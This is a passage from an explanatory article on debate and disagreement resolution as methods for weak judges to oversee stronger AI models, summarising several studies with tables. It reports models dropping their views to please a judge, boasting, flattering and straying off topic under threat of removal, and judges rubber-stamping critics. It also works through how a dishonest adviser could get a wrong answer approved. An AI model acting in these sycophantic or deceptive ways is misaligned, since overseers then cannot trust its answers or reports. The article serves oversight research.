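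Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not treat the confidential statement as the model's true belief. The model may have written what someone in its role would say in private. Either way, the public agreement depended on who was listening. A judge who controls a debater's reward has much more influence than a fictional sponsor. In experiments by Carro and colleagues on moral questions, models often dropped their own view for one the judge seemed likely to favour. A debater might therefore concede a point because the judge appears to expect it.

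### Competing too hard

Strong pressure to win can produce the opposite fault. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told groups of four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) that only one participant could win and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". Another model scored their messages for boasting, aggression, inflammatory language and flattery.

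On persuasive essays, the average score for these behaviours rose from 0.27 in ordinary discussion to 1.18 under threat of removal. The models' factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of debates that drifted off topic rose from 14.7% to 80.7%. The effects were smaller on research questions with a definite answer, where accuracy fell from 24% to 20%. Boasting increased most, followed by inflammatory language, then aggression.

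Ma and colleagues did not count concessions, so the experiment does not show directly that competition made models more stubborn. But changing the subject is a form of evasion, and a model praising its own proposal has little reason to discuss the proposal's flaws. Another limitation is that the threat of removal is far more dramatic than the usual instruction to win a debate.

A fair judge who commented on the quality of each proposal reduced the competitive behaviour. The essay score fell from 1.18 to 0.71, and factual accuracy partly recovered. But accuracy on the research questions fell further, from 20% to 10%. Ma and colleagues suggest the judge's comments discouraged the speculative guesses these questions require. A judge who favoured particular models regardless of their proposals prompted more flattery, especially from Gemini, Grok and Claude.

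### Teaching a model when to give way

Making models more stubborn to reduce conformity can also block good concessions. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* tested an instruction to think independently on the fifth of GPT-4o's answers that the model seemed most likely to change. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes messages that merely express disagreement, such as "are you sure?", from those that supply new evidence. A model should be ready to change its answer when it gets new evidence, but not when it meets disagreement alone.

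In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) tried to train this ability. Two small models discussed trivia questions, and the researchers recorded several possible replies at each turn. They scored a reply by how many right answers it contained or led to later in the conversation, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. Some models learned only from examples of resisting a wrong answer, some only from examples of accepting a right one, and some from an equal mixture. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

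| Training | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 59% |
| Accepting only | 72% | 57% |
| Resisting only | 45% | 19% |
| Balanced | 38% | 60% |

Before training, the model was more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Training it to resist made it keep more right answers but also far more wrong ones. Only balanced training made it give way more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The larger Llama 3.1 70B did better, abandoning 20% of its right answers and correcting 69% of its wrong ones. Before training, the challenge "I don't think so. Are you sure?" cut its accuracy from 73% to 40%, but after training it made almost no difference.

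In Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' study, whether the smaller model switched depended on how probable it found its own answer and the alternative. The confidence of the other speaker's tone had no significant effect. Probability is a better reason to concede than a confident tone, but it helps only if the model can recognise the right answer once someone suggests it. The benefits extended from trivia to teams answering commonsense questions. However, those models were learning to reach the right answer. A debater that learns to win before a judge would still lose by conceding, even if it could tell exactly when it was wrong.

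## Are verdicts more accurate when debaters are free to concede?

A debater loses by conceding only if the rules treat a concession as a defeat. Designers can instead let a debater choose its answer before the debate, let a critic accept the answer it was meant to attack, or let both sides change their minds during the debate. With each of these freedoms, the debaters settle some disagreements that the judge would otherwise have decided. Verdicts become more accurate if the debaters settle more of those disagreements correctly than the judge would have, and less accurate if they settle fewer correctly.

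### Choosing an answer before the debate

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared assigned and open debates on nine sets of questions. Each question had a right and a wrong answer. The debaters and consultants were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

In the open debates, one debater defended the answer the model gave when asked directly, and its opponent had to defend the other answer. Open consultants also defended the model's own answer.

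| Questions | Assigned debate compared with assigned consultancy | Assigned debate compared with the judge alone | Open debate compared with open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a text hidden from the judge | More accurate | More accurate, except with the weakest judge | Less accurate |
| Mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, with nothing hidden | More accurate | Little or no gain with middling judges, worse with the weakest and the strongest | About equal with the strongest judge, less accurate with weaker ones |
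| About images | More accurate | No clear difference | About equal |

Debate lost its advantage over consultancy once the models could choose which answer to defend, because consultants then defended the right answer much more often. An assigned consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, while an open consultant defends the model's own answer, which was right for 88% of the questions about hidden texts, 84% of those with nothing hidden and 71% of those about images. A judge who always believed an open consultant would be right just as often.

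Open debate was still much better at exposing the model's mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is right on 84 questions out of 100. In consultancy, the judge accepts 95% of its right answers and rejects 15% of its wrong ones, compared with 88% and 45% in debate. Judge accuracy is about 82% in consultancy and 81% in debate, but the judge catches seven of the 16 mistakes in debate and only two in consultancy. A judge who accepted every answer would be right 84% of the time, more often than with either method, but a developer who trained the model on those verdicts would reward all of its mistakes.

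The opponent in these open debates could not choose which answer to defend. For this comparison, Kenton and colleagues picked out the assigned debates in which a debater happened to have the answer it would have given anyway, rather than running new debates. They suggested that future researchers let both debaters choose, even if both chose the same answer.

If one debater is required to object, the judge will hear an objection but may not understand it. The researchers read 12 logic-puzzle debates that the strongest judge had decided wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

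### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues took up the suggestion in 2026 by letting the critic concede. In their debates, a proposer wrote a solution, and the critic studied it and said whether it agreed. Both then spoke for two rounds, and the judge decided whether the solution was right. Elasky and colleagues warned the critic in its prompt that it would lose if it disagreed with a solution the judge found correct.

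The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. In a June 2026 update, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added competition mathematics. They compared four formats, which differ in what the judge sees:

- the solution alone
- the solution and the proposer's defence of it (open consultancy)
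- the solution and the critic's opening statement
- the full debate

The proposers were usually right, so a judge could score well by approving every solution. The researchers therefore used a measure called macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong solutions and averages the two scores. If a proposer was right 60.8% of the time, a judge who approved all its solutions would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The first four columns of numbers below give macro-F1, and the last gives the change in ordinary accuracy from consultancy to full debate, in percentage points.

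| Task, proposer and critic / judge | Solution alone | With defence | With critic's opening | Full debate | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 | +10.8 |
| Puzzles, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 | +10.9 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | +7.6 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 | +1.3 |
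| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 | +0.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 | +2.5 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 | +5.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 | +1.5 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows, but the gains in accuracy in the other three were the smallest and could be due to chance. The next smallest gain, 2.5 points for the larger Qwen models in mathematics, is modest but reliable. In mathematics, though, consultancy is a poor baseline, because the proposer's defence misled the judges. The gpt-oss judge did as well when it saw only the solution as it did after a full debate.

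Most of the improvement on puzzles and code came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. With Gemini, the judge approved a wrong solution in 18.3% of consultancies and 8.3% of debates. The figures were 27.7% and 18.5% with Opus, and 16.0% and 8.7% with the larger Qwen models on code. Judges rejected correct solutions about as rarely in debates as in consultancies.

### What a voluntary objection tells the judge

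If a critic must object, only the content of its argument can help the judge. Letting the critic agree gives the judge a second piece of evidence, which is whether it chose to object. How useful this evidence is depends on how often the critic misses real flaws and invents false ones. Elasky and colleagues counted both for puzzles and code, as shares of all debates. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

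| Critic | Missed a flaw | Invented an objection | Solution right when the critic agreed | Solution wrong when the critic objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, puzzles | 8.3% | 0.8% | 88% | 97% |
| Opus 4.6, puzzles | 20.2% | 1.7% | 74% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, code | 7.2% | 3.5% | 91% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120B, code | 17.3% | 3.0% | 79% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 13.0% | 10.7% | 81% | 67% |

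Between 26% and 40% of the solutions were wrong, depending on the proposer. When Gemini objected to a solution, it was wrong 97% of the time, although that figure rests on only 36 objections. Agreement was weaker evidence that a solution was right, since Opus and gpt-oss approved about half of the wrong solutions they saw, usually because they had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the solution only within it. A judge should therefore give more weight to an objection from a critic that is free to concede than to its full concession.

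Critics invented more objections to code than to puzzles. Elasky and colleagues attribute this to how easy it is to write a plausible but mistaken account of what a program does. In one debate, a critic traced a correct program but left out a step that reduced a counter, and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of the correct answer, 3. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the trace.

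The critic could not have changed its position at that stage, because the rules fixed both sides' positions after the opening. This may be one reason why the rebuttals had so little effect. With the Gemini, Opus and larger Qwen models, the judge reached the same verdict on 94 to 99% of the puzzles and programming problems whether or not it saw the rebuttals. Extra argument alone did not help either. When two consultants independently wrote and defended solutions to the programming problems, the judge assessed them no better than with one consultant, and a small judge did worse.

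### When the judge ignores the critic, or only repeats it

A critic that was free to concede improved verdicts when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. One programming problem was to build a tree whose branches had a given total size. The smallest total for three nodes is 5, but the proposer's program also accepted 3 and 4. Without a critic, the judge tried the supplied examples and one trivial case, and approved the program. After the critic explained the minimum, the judge tested a three-node tree itself and found the mistake.

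The gpt-oss judge wrongly dismissed a similar objection. The critic correctly warned that a program would fail when its input was 0, although it misreported the number the program would print. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for 0, which it did not, and approved the program with 99% confidence. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, this judge had done its own checking 67 to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31% of the time with one. Another AI model classified the verdicts and no person checked its labels, but the drop is too large to be explained by a small inconsistency in labelling.

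Even the successful judges may have added little to the critic's opinion. With Gemini, the critic was right about 90.9% of solutions and the judge was right about 91.7% after the debate. With the larger Qwen models on code, the figures were 89.4% and 87.9%. When that critic was wrong, the judge's recall, the share of cases it labels correctly, fell from 0.875 to 0.466. The questions a critic gets wrong are probably harder, so some of the fall is expected, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly rubber-stamped the critic's opinion.

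Replacing the weaker Qwen judge with a copy of the debaters' own model supports this suspicion. Macro-F1 for verdicts after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, but for verdicts after debate it hardly changed (0.833 and 0.837). The critic had supplied an ability that the weaker judge lacked, and the stronger judge needed that help less.

In a comment on the update, a researcher who had worked on adversarial debate objected that the format "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and does not test what happens when debaters try to win. Elasky and colleagues agreed that the format is not adversarial. They describe a reward rule for future training in which one debater gains and the other loses if the two disagree. If the debaters agree, neither gains, and both lose if the solution they agree on is wrong.

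This rule discourages concession less than one that rewards the critic for every vote against the solution. Suppose the critic gains 1 point for winning a disagreement and loses 1 for losing it. If it objects to a right solution and has a 30% chance of fooling the judge, it can expect to lose 0.4 points. It loses nothing by agreeing if the judge accepts the solution, so it should agree. If its chance of fooling the judge is above 50%, it should object. The rule would therefore protect honest agreement only when the judge is hard to fool, and nobody has yet published a test of it in training.

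### Letting both sides change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, went further and removed the contest altogether. Their method borrows from human mediation, in which a mediator helps two parties find the point that divides them (the crux) instead of ruling on the whole dispute. The two models act as advisers with a shared aim of finding the right answer:

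1. Each adviser answers a multiple-choice question independently and explains its reasoning.
2. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning and lists every specific conflict between them, such as a different number or an unstated assumption.
3. For each conflict, the adviser says whether its own argument is stronger, the other's is stronger, or neither is.
4. It keeps its answer or adopts the other one, rewrites its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
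5. They repeat this until they agree, for up to five turns.
6. A weaker model then judges the result. It may reject an answer on which the advisers agree.

The researchers drew questions from three collections of expert-level problems and kept 620 on which exactly one of the two advisers was right at the start. One pair of advisers was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

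In the comparison debates, each model had to defend its own first answer to the end. Another baseline used two independent advisers, who each wrote five rounds of argument without seeing the other's.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent advisers | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
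| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger adviser alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution was more accurate than debate by about 13 percentage points on average, and in ten of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set. But judges were right slightly less than half the time after debates, so they would have done slightly better by tossing a coin between the two advisers' answers, one of which was always right.

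Always trusting the stronger adviser, with no discussion or judge, would have been more accurate on average than disagreement resolution. With GPT-4o and Claude, disagreement resolution was about eight percentage points less accurate than taking Claude's answer. It was about three points more accurate than taking Kimi's answer. The comparison is a little unfair to disagreement resolution, however, because a supervisor may not know which adviser is stronger on a new kind of question.

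A second test by Jiang and colleagues gives better evidence that discussion can help. They removed questions until each adviser was initially right about half the time, so that trusting either one would give about 50% accuracy. Averaged across the 12 combinations, disagreement resolution produced the right answer about 59% of the time and debate about 42%. Overall, then, the exchange in disagreement resolution led the advisers to the right answer more often than chance. Disagreement resolution failed on the hardest set, drawn from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-4o and Claude led the judges to the right answer only 34 to 36% of the time.

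### How agreement bypasses the judge

By the end of the discussions, the advisers agreed on at least 96% of the questions in every set. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to check whether their shared reasoning was sound, but it accepted the agreed answer in 363 of 365 cases with one pair of advisers and all 242 with the other. It had to settle only 12 disagreements between advisers.

Jiang and colleagues give an approximate formula for judge accuracy that makes the consequences clear. In simplified notation, it is

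accuracy ≈ *aT* + *bqD*.

*T* is the share of questions on which both advisers end with the right answer, and *D* is the share on which they still disagree. The judge accepts an agreed answer with probability *a*. When the advisers disagree, the judge picks one of their answers with probability *b*, and that choice is right with probability *q*. On the remaining questions, both advisers end with the same wrong answer. These questions add almost nothing to the judge's accuracy, because the judge would have to reject the agreed answer and find the right one alone.

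Suppose the advisers agree on the right answer 66% of the time, agree on a wrong one 30% of the time and still disagree 4% of the time, which is close to the results for GLM and Kimi. Let *a* be 0.995 and *b* be 1. A judge who can only guess between two answers (*q* = 0.5) reaches an accuracy of 0.657 + 0.020, or about 68%. A judge who picks the right side of a disagreement 90% of the time reaches 0.657 + 0.036, or about 69%. The gain is small because picking the right side only matters in the 4% of cases where the advisers still disagree.

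In a debate where nobody may concede, *D* is 1 and *T* is 0, so accuracy is *bq*. The guessing judge is right 50% of the time and the better judge 90%. With these numbers, debate is the better method if the judge settles more than about 68% of disagreements correctly.

The experiment showed the same reversal on a smaller scale. Three judges evaluated discussions between GPT-4o and Claude. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 percentage points with the judge that was weakest at answering the questions alone, but did worse than debate by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger judges.

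Jiang and colleagues also prove a theorem that discussion is better when the judge is weak enough and the advisers are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. The proof guarantees that both advisers end up right with probability at least 1 − 8β, where β is the average squared gap between an adviser's confidence and the outcome (1 if the adviser is right, 0 if it is wrong). For a guarantee of 90%, β can be at most 0.0125. The measured values ranged from 0.068 to about 0.14 when the advisers moved to or kept a right answer, and from 0.41 to 0.55 when they moved to or kept a wrong one. Even the lowest value would guarantee only 46%. The theorem therefore describes better advisers than the ones in the experiment, so the evidence for the method comes from the measured results.

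Judges can also give up a right answer when they confer. Carro and colleagues let groups of judges discuss a debate before deciding. In groups of similar judges, a minority switched from the right answer to a wrong one more often than from a wrong answer to the right one. This happened even when the minority with the right answer had been more confident. The pattern reversed in groups of different kinds of judges. Among human judges, a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result of any group method they tried.

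### Who gives way

Jiang and colleagues report how often each model kept or changed its answer, and whether that answer had been right. Their figures give these switching rates:

| Model | Switched when wrong | Switched when right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% |
| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% |

GPT-4o almost always adopted the other adviser's answer, whether or not it was better, so its concessions gave the judge no useful information about who was right. Kimi switched much less often, but its switches were more informative because it was nearly twice as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one.

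These percentages are calculated over individual decisions, so long discussions count more than short ones. In one example, the puzzle was to find the intermediate result needed to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. Claude correctly chose 3/7, since (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24, while GPT-4o chose 6.

On the first turn, the two advisers persuaded each other and swapped answers. On the second, they swapped back. On the third, GPT-4o adopted 3/7 again while Claude kept it, because Claude had found the error in GPT-4o's calculation, 3 × 7 + 3, which left out one of the sevens. The discussion ended with the right answer, but each adviser had given it up once, which added two such cases to the totals. In a debate on the same puzzle, where Claude had to keep defending 3/7, it pointed out the missing seven in the fourth round, and the judge also chose correctly.

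A simple model shows how much the gap between the two rates matters. Suppose two advisers disagree, one of them is right, and both decide at the same time whether to switch. They agree on the right answer if only the wrong adviser switches, and on the wrong answer if only the right adviser does. Otherwise they try again. If both behave like Kimi, which switches 48% of the time when it is wrong and 27% when it is right, they agree on the right answer with probability 0.48 × 0.73, or 0.35, on each turn, and on the wrong one with probability 0.27 × 0.52, or 0.14. About 71% of their agreements are therefore right. If both behave like GPT-4o, only about 52% are right, which is barely better than chance.

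### Where fixed opposition is safer

Letting debaters concede helps most when the judge can do little better than guess between two arguments and the debaters are much more likely to give up wrong answers than right ones. Developers can test for both conditions using questions with known answers. Letting a critic agree also helps if the critic rarely invents objections, because the judge can then treat an objection as a sign that the answer may be wrong.

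The danger is greater if a debater is dishonest. Jiang and colleagues assume that their advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and argue that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest adviser. But disagreement resolution seems more vulnerable. Suppose a dishonest adviser defends a wrong answer and never switches, while its honest partner has the right answer and, like Kimi, has a 27% chance of giving it up on each turn. There is a 79% chance that the honest adviser gives in by the end of the fifth turn, and a judge who accepts nearly every agreement will then approve the wrong answer. In a fixed debate, the honest adviser would still be objecting, and the judge could still side with it.

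The researchers did not test a dishonest adviser. In the closest test, they told an adviser to make its partner feel validated and agree quickly, which hardly changed accuracy on one set of questions (68.3% at most, compared with 67.5% normally). An adviser that flatters its partner while looking for the right answer is much less dangerous than one trying to get a wrong answer accepted.

Training can also remove the benefit of letting a critic concede if it rewards objecting more than agreeing. Freedom to concede also doesn't help when both sides start with the same error. Every question in the study by Jiang and colleagues began with a disagreement, so the advisers always knew that something was in dispute. Two copies of one model, however, may independently make the same mistake and have nothing to discuss. An opponent that must argue for another answer will at least dispute the shared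 one, and the judge may then spot the mistake.

Designers could combine the two approaches by letting debaters concede and then assigning a new critic to attack the answer they agree on. The critic's opening statement might be enough, since later rebuttals added little in the study by Elasky and colleagues. But the critic would have to attack right answers as well as wrong ones, so its value would depend on the judge.

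Suppose again that debaters agree on the right answer to 66 questions out of 100 and on a wrong answer to 30. If the compulsory critic persuades a fairly able judge to reject 5% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, the judge catches 12 mistakes and loses about three right answers. If a weaker judge rejects 40% of both, it also catches 12 mistakes but loses about 26 right answers.
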